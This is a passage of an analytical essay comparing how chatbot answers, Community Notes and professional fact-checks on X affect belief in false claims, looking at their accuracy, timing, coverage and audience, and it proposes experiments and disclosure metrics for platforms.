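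### Effects on claims without a label

A large checking system can also change what people believe about claims it never examines. Pennycook and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Wack and Warren, found that warnings on some false headlines made unlabelled ones seem more accurate. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. A reader who thinks fact-checkers look at everything can take a missing warning as approval.

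That inference is reasonable if checkers really do catch most false posts. If *b* is the share of posts that are false and checkers label a share *c* of those, without labelling any true ones, the chance that an unlabelled post is false is

*b* × (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *b* × *c*).

Suppose 30% of posts are false. If checkers label half of the false ones, the chance that an unlabelled post is false drops from 30% to about 18%. If they label only 5%, it drops only to about 29%. Readers who assume checkers label half of false posts when they label only 5% will trust unlabelled posts too much.

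Increased belief in unlabelled false posts can cancel the benefit of the labels. If labelling a tenth of false posts lowers belief in them by ten points, a rise of just over one point in belief in the other nine-tenths leaves people believing as many falsehoods as before. Discernment could still improve, because unlabelled true posts would probably gain credibility too. Researchers therefore need to report belief in true and false claims separately, as well as the difference between them.

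If a system also confirmed true claims, as chatbots already do when someone asks, a missing label would be less informative. X doesn't display Community Notes that say a post is accurate, so a post might have no note because it is true, because nobody checked it, or because raters disagreed.

Interventions can also make people more sceptical of all information, whether true or false. Wack and Warren report that Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that fact-checks, media literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible. The general warning in the first table is an extreme case, because it reduced belief in true and false information equally.

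An intervention can improve discernment, the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones, and still leave people with more false beliefs overall. This can happen because discernment gives true and false claims equal weight, although people see far more true ones. Suppose 5% of the claims someone sees are false, and a campaign lowers belief in false claims by ten percentage points and in true claims by one. Discernment rises by nine points, but out of every 1,000 claims, the person rejects five more false ones and 9.5 more true ones. A chatbot that too readily calls claims false could have the same effect on a much larger scale.

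### Why the experiments disagree

The accuracy of the answers explains much of the difference between the results. ChatGPT 3.5 was right about barely half of the headlines in 2023 and didn't improve readers' discernment. GPT-5.1 was right about most of them and did improve it. The AI in the first conspiracy experiments made almost no false claims and had large effects. Readers can catch some mistakes, but they didn't do so reliably enough in any of these experiments to make accuracy unimportant.

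Giving reasons makes an answer more persuasive whether or not it is right. The conspiracy experiments provide the best evidence of the benefit, since belief fell only a third as much without facts and arguments. Si and colleagues' results show that reasons can also make wrong answers more persuasive. Asking a chatbot to explain its answers is therefore useful when the chatbot is accurate, but it can't make up for inaccuracy.

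Whether the reader wanted the answer also matters. In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the claims and showed everyone an answer. The conspiracy believers chose their own theory, but they hadn't asked anyone to refute it. People on X decide when to ask, and some already want a particular answer. When Wack and Warren had an LLM classify requests to Grok, it labelled 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Someone who tags Grok to embarrass another user may not change their own mind, although other people reading the exchange might.

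The studies also measured belief over very different periods. DeVerna, Si, He and their colleagues all asked for a judgement during the task, while the first conspiracy study followed people for two months. The effect of a short verdict on a headline someone barely cares about could fade much sooner than the effect of a conversation about a long-held belief. It is also unclear how long the effect of a wrong verdict lasts, and researchers can't ethically leave participants misinformed for two months to find out.

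### A field experiment on real requests

A platform such as X could settle much of this by randomising the answers that consenting users receive when they ask about a post. One group would get the chatbot's normal answer with reasons and sources, another only its verdict, and a third the most relevant sources without a verdict. A control group would get no answer for a day. The platform would also hide the chatbot's replies to other people about that post so that the control group couldn't read them.

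The chatbot would also write a full answer for each person in the control group, but the platform would store it without showing it to them. Professional fact-checkers would later judge all the answers without knowing who had read them. Researchers could then compare people who had read a wrong answer with people in the control group whose stored answer was wrong, without planting any errors. Anyone who had received a wrong answer would get a correction as soon as the fact-checkers found the error. Researchers could therefore measure the effect of a wrong answer only until it was corrected, but they could follow the effects of right answers for much longer.

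After an hour, a week and two months, participants would rate the claim they had asked about. They would also rate true and false claims that nobody in the experiment had asked about, to show whether the answers had changed how well they could tell true claims from false ones or just made them more sceptical. A separate random sample would see the public exchanges without asking anything, since bystanders also see replies on X. Half of the participants would see the chatbot's real name and half a neutral one.

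The experiment has to be large enough for each group to include enough people who receive a wrong answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in the share of people who believe a claim, each group needs about 1,570 such people (2 × 2.8² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,568). If 10% of answers are wrong and half of the participants complete each questionnaire, that means about 31,400 requests per group, or 125,000 for the four main groups. Users sent Grok and Perplexity at least 6,400 requests a day in 2025, so the experiment would take about 20 days if everyone agreed to take part and 200 days if one in ten did. If many people asked about the same posts, the experiment would need more participants because their answers would share the same errors, but the fact-checkers would have far fewer claims to investigate.

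## Whether corrections arrive in time and reach enough people

Even an accurate, persuasive correction can't help someone who saw the false post before the correction existed or who never sees the correction. Social media posts get most of their views within hours, but a fact-check or Community Note often takes longer to appear, and most doubtful posts never get either one.

### How much of the audience is left

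If a post's new views halve every *h* hours, the share of its views still to come after *t* hours is

2^(−*t* ÷ *h*).

If *h* is two hours, a correction that appears after one hour can affect about 71% of views. After six hours it can affect 12.5%, and after 12 hours, 1.6%.

Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, measured how quickly views really arrive. They checked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets 1,000 times over 11 hours, and once more after a day. The median tweet got half of its first-day views within 79.5 minutes. But views don't halve at a steady rate. They arrive very fast at first and then slow to a trickle that lasts much longer than the formula predicts. For many tweets, a logarithmic curve fitted better. One such curve is

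share of first-day views received = ln(1 + *a* × *t*) ÷ ln(1 + 24 × *a*).

If *a* is 12.16, half of the views arrive within 79.5 minutes, as they did for the median tweet.

Reposts continue for longer. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) found an average half-life of 6.25 hours for reposts of posts that eventually displayed a note. The table shows how much spread a correction could still affect under each assumption.

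| Correction appears after | Views, halving every 2 hours | Views, halving every 79.5 minutes | Views, logarithmic curve | Reposts, halving every 6.25 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 59% | 55% | 90% |
| 6 hours | 12.5% | 4% | 24% | 51% |
| 12 hours | 1.6% | 0.2% | 12% | 26% |
| 18.1 hours | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 5% | 13% |

A late correction is therefore more useful than the simple formula suggests. The columns for views don't describe viral falsehoods well, because Pfeffer and colleagues sampled ordinary tweets, most of which hardly anyone saw. A post popular enough to attract a note probably keeps getting views for longer.

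### How long corrections take

The last row of the table uses the median delay that Chuai and colleagues found between a post and its displayed note, for posts from October 2022 to June 2024. That delay includes the time before someone writes a note and the time volunteers take to rate it. For misleading posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours until the first note and another 7.2 hours until raters reached a verdict. Raters never reached a verdict on 87.9% of the notes.

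*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that, across all subjects, displayed notes appeared a median of 6.2 hours after they were written. Notes written longer after the original post took longer to be approved and were approved less often, possibly because fewer people still see an old post and rate its notes.

Raters don't seem to be keeping up with the growing number of notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that note submissions rose 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell 35%. Total ratings therefore grew by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). Some of the 35% fall may be temporary, since newer notes have had less time to collect ratings.

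Professional checks of new claims are usually even slower, but a claim can circulate for much longer than any one post. Once a fact-checker has published a verdict, Meta's software can label a matching copy soon after someone posts it, when almost none of its eventual audience has seen it. Notes could work the same way. *Community Notes Across Platforms* looked for posts on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, that repeated claims noted on X. Some appeared after raters had approved the note, so Bluesky could have shown the correction from the start. Others appeared earlier, so people would have begun reading them before Bluesky could add the correction.

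### What happens after a note appears

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated the effect of notes by comparing each noted post with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of posts without a displayed note. They chose the weights so that the mix had spread at the same pace as the noted post until the note appeared. The mix's later growth shows roughly how the post would have spread without the note. Between March and June 2023, posts got 46.1% fewer reposts and 44.1% fewer likes after a note than this method predicted. The reduction in views was less than half as large.

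Chuai and colleagues used a different comparison, difference-in-differences. They paired posts that had a displayed note with posts that had only undisplayed notes, matching them on features such as the author's follower count and the post's topic. They then compared how reposts changed in each group. Suppose that before the note appears, two paired posts each get 100 reposts an hour. Later, the post without a displayed note gets 50 an hour and the noted post gets 20. The noted post would have fallen to 50 anyway, so the note reduced its reposts from 50 to 20, or by 60%.

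The measured reduction in the spread of misleading posts averaged 61.2%. A 2024 preprint of the study, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues' *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, reported 62.0%. The reduction grew from 36.3% in the first hour after a fact-check appeared to 67.4% in the twelfth, and it was smaller for political posts and posts from influential accounts.

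The estimates of 46% and 61% differ largely because the studies cover different dates. Slaughter and colleagues note that the other team's monthly estimates for the same four months of 2023 ranged from 45.6% to 55.2%. In the preprint, the effect rose from 24.5% in the first month of the programme to 70.5% by the end of the study. Two teams using different methods got similar results for the same period, which is good evidence that displayed notes reduce sharing.

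Both methods would overestimate a note's effect if something else discouraged sharing at the same time. For example, a newspaper might expose a hoax, leading raters to approve the note and users to stop sharing the post within the same hour. Chuai and colleagues found that their result held even if other factors had made the two groups diverge after the note by twice as much as they ever had before it, so gradual divergence is unlikely to explain the result.

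Some users respond to a note by deleting their post. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below X's display threshold, since the two sets should otherwise be very similar. Displaying a note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%. In the preprint's data, users deleted 9.8% of posts without a displayed note, so that increase in odds would raise the share to about 17%. Deleting a post prevents further views but also removes the correction.

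Professional checks reduce the spread of false stories too, according to *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, a study done in partnership with AFP. For 18 months the researchers recorded the stories that AFP's fact-checkers proposed at their daily meetings, then compared the ones AFP checked with similar ones it left aside. This is a good comparison because AFP's staff had thought every story worth considering. But editors may have picked the stories they expected to spread furthest, so the study may understate the effect. The results also come from Facebook, where a "false" rating led Meta to show the post to fewer people, so the study doesn't measure the effect of a published article alone.

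### Why total exposure falls much less

A note can't prevent reposts that have already happened. Its effect on a post's total spread is roughly

share of reposts still to come × reduction after the note.

Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes prevented an average of 14.9% of a post's reposts over its first 36 hours. Because notes reduced reposts by 61.2% after they were displayed, this average implies that about 24% of reposts were still to come when the typical note appeared. The average post with a note got 1,792 reposts, 19% fewer than the 2,222 predicted without one. This reduction is larger than 14.9% because the posts that spread most lost a larger share of their reposts.

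The researchers calculate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if X had displayed every note two hours after the post. AI can bring X closer to this by writing notes sooner, but raters still need time. The median post is about three hours old when it reaches the widest of X's feeds for AI writers. If an AI submitted a note at that point and X displayed it 6.2 hours later, about 36% of the post's reposts would still be to come, and the note would prevent about 22% of the total. If rating took no time, the note would prevent about 44%. *Better with Experience* (2026), which proposes AI agents that write notes about health, also acknowledges that faster writing doesn't remove the rating delay. Raters had found only 10.1% of the health notes in its data helpful.

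These figures describe reposts, and views probably fall by less. Many people see a post because they follow its author or because X recommends it, so it can keep gaining views after people stop sharing it. A note can still do some good even if it doesn't reduce views, because anyone who sees the post after X displays the note can read the correction with it.

### How many doubted posts get a note

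The studies of sharing cover only posts that volunteers had written notes on. Wack and Warren started instead with 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify. They counted how many had notes, and also weighted each post by its likes because view counts were not available.

| Posts | With any note | With a displayed note | Share of likes on posts with a displayed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15.6% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
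| Grok judged false | 25.7% | 7.0% | 11.1% |
| Grok judged true | 10.4% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

Volunteers concentrated on popular posts. Of the fifth of posts with the most likes, 6.2% had a displayed note, compared with 0.1% of the fifth with the fewest. Many of the most-liked posts without a displayed note were accurate and didn't need one.

The few notes that were displayed usually appeared after the first recorded request to Grok. Only 5.7% of them were already visible when that request was made, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after it.

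The true and false labels in the table are Grok's own, and chatbots make many mistakes. Grok labeled about half of the posts with a clear verdict as true, and Perplexity's model agreed with roughly four in five of the verdicts it could check. Wack and Warren used the agreement rates to adjust Grok's verdicts and estimated the share of true posts at 50.2%, counting each request separately (95% confidence interval 46.3% to 54.3%). This suggests Grok's verdicts weren't simply skewed toward true or false, but the two models may share some errors.

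Multiplying coverage by effect gives a rough estimate of how much notes reduce the spread of false posts overall. Posts with a displayed note received 11.1% of the likes on posts that Grok judged false. If notes reduced the total spread of those posts by 14.9%, they reduced the spread of all the posts judged false by about 1.7% (0.111 × 0.149). The true figure could be higher, because notes may appear sooner now than they did before mid-2024 and some of the likes they prevented are missing from the count, but it would have to be several times higher for notes to make a large difference.

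### Confirming accurate posts

If about half of the posts that people doubt turn out to be true, many of those people need confirmation that what they saw is accurate. Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 experimental articles that found people are worse at recognising true news than false news. Someone who rejects an accurate flood warning has also been misled, even if nobody lied to them.

X lets volunteers write notes saying that a post is not misleading, but it never displays them. Wack and Warren found that the public scoring code excludes these notes however well they score. In March 2022 the company stopped giving them any status because raters often said the post didn't need a note. It later let raters reject such notes again, and says it plans to let raters mark them helpful too.

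Volunteers still wrote 2,981 confirming notes, 27.3% of all notes in the sample, on 1,557 posts. Raters called these notes helpful in 60.6% of ratings, compared with 50.0% for notes that flagged a post as misleading.

The detailed figures make the case for displaying confirming notes look weaker. Volunteers wrote 1,037 confirming notes on posts that Grok judged false and 1,046 on posts that it judged true. Raters liked the notes on "false" posts slightly more, at 62.2% "helpful" against 58.6%. Unless Grok was wrong about most of the posts it judged false, a simple vote would have put confirmations under many false claims. Some of these notes may have been objections to another volunteer's note rather than attempts to verify the post. X's scoring method might also have rejected many of them, since it requires agreement between raters with different views. X could test this by scoring old confirming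 notes as if they were eligible and having fact-checkers examine the ones that pass.

Professional fact-checkers could also confirm more claims. Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 verdicts in one collection, the median had rated only 1.1% of claims true. The exception was Wisconsin Watch, an American news organisation that answers readers' questions with a yes or no. It confirmed the claim in 73.7% of its checks. The difference suggests that fact-checkers confirm few claims mainly because of how they choose what to check.

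### Fast answers, small audiences

Chatbots check claims quickly and confirm about as many as they reject. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X from March to May 2025, the first months after X made the chatbot available in replies. About 18% were requests to verify something. The median response time was 2.68 minutes. By early 2026, Wack and Warren found a median of 59 seconds.

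Grok replies only after someone asks. The median verification request came about six hours after the post appeared, when half of its reposts had probably happened. That was still about 15 hours before the median first displayed note. In 85.7% of the cases where a note was eventually displayed, someone had called on Grok first.

Most of the answers get few views. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' data had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found that half of Grok's replies from August to November 2025 had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. It also found that Grok answered only about 62% of the posts that called on it. A few replies may have had large audiences, so the medians don't show the total number of readers.

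Hundreds of replies may still reach only a tiny part of a viral post's audience. Grok replied 312 times about the fake video of Tel Aviv's airport, which had more than 6.8 million views. If each reply had 44 views, together they would have had about 13,700, or 0.2% of the video's total. If replies under such a popular video got ten times as many views, the figure would be 2%. Many of the replies were wrong, so their small audience also limited the harm.

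Notes and chatbot answers mostly cover different posts. Of the 69,157 posts that users asked Grok about, 4.9% had a note. Of those they asked it to verify, 10% had a note and 2.2% had one that was displayed. After allowing for likes, replies and other features, Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between the number of requests to Grok and whether a post got a displayed note. Volunteers don't seem to use the requests to decide what to check, although X now uses them to choose posts for its widest feed for AI writers.

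### The four routes compared

| Route | Delay | Coverage | Audience | Who approves the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional checks | Hours to weeks for a new claim; very little for a copy that software recognises | Few new claims, but many copies: over 17 million labelled Facebook posts in the EU in half a year | The organisation's readers and people who see a labelled post | Editors |
| Human notes | Median of 18.1 hours from post to display in 2022–2024 | With AI notes, 3.3% of posts that users asked Grok to verify | Anyone who sees the post after display | Volunteers with differing views |
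| AI notes | Median post age of three hours on reaching the widest feed, plus writing and rating | About half of displayed notes in June 2026 | Anyone who sees the post after display | The same volunteers |
| Chatbot answers on X | About a minute after a request, but the median request to verify came six hours after the post | Posts that someone asks about, if Grok replies | Half of replies had 20 views or fewer | Nobody |

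Corrections that need human approval appear where the post's audience can see them, but they are slow or cover few posts. Chatbots answer far more questions, but mostly just for the person who asked. AI notes come closest to combining speed with a large audience. Miller and colleagues report that notes from SpaceXAI's own AI writer received 55% of all views of displayed notes in June 2026. They don't report how long after the post those notes appeared, or how many people had seen the post by then.

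### What platforms would have to publish

Platforms usually report how many notes or labels they display, which reveals little about exposure. The more useful quantity is

uncorrected views = views of false posts that never get a correction + views of the others before their correction appears.

Suppose false posts get 100 million views a day, 11 million of them on posts that eventually get a note, and a quarter of those 11 million come after the note appears. Then 2.75 million views include a correction, and the other 97.25 million don't. If the number of displayed notes rose by 86%, as it did on X in the year to September 2026, and nothing else changed, uncorrected views would fall by only about 2.4%.

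To calculate the real figure, outsiders would need a random sample of everything people saw, with widely viewed posts more likely to be included. The sample has to include posts that nobody flagged, because flagged posts alone can't show how many false posts went unflagged. Independent fact-checkers would judge which posts were false. For each one, the platform would publish hourly view counts, when any note or label appeared, and how many views included it. The platform would also keep these records after an author deleted the post, link copies of the same claim, and report how many people read any chatbot replies.

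Even these records couldn't prove that corrections had reduced exposure, since false posts might have become less popular for other reasons. X could test this without withholding notes from anyone. It could take posts with new, unrated notes, choose half of them at random, and show their notes to extra raters straight away. The other half would wait for ratings as they do now. Comparing uncorrected views of the false posts in the two groups after a week would show how much exposure faster rating prevents. X would have to recruit the extra raters for the test, because taking them from other notes would slow corrections in the comparison group and exaggerate the benefit.
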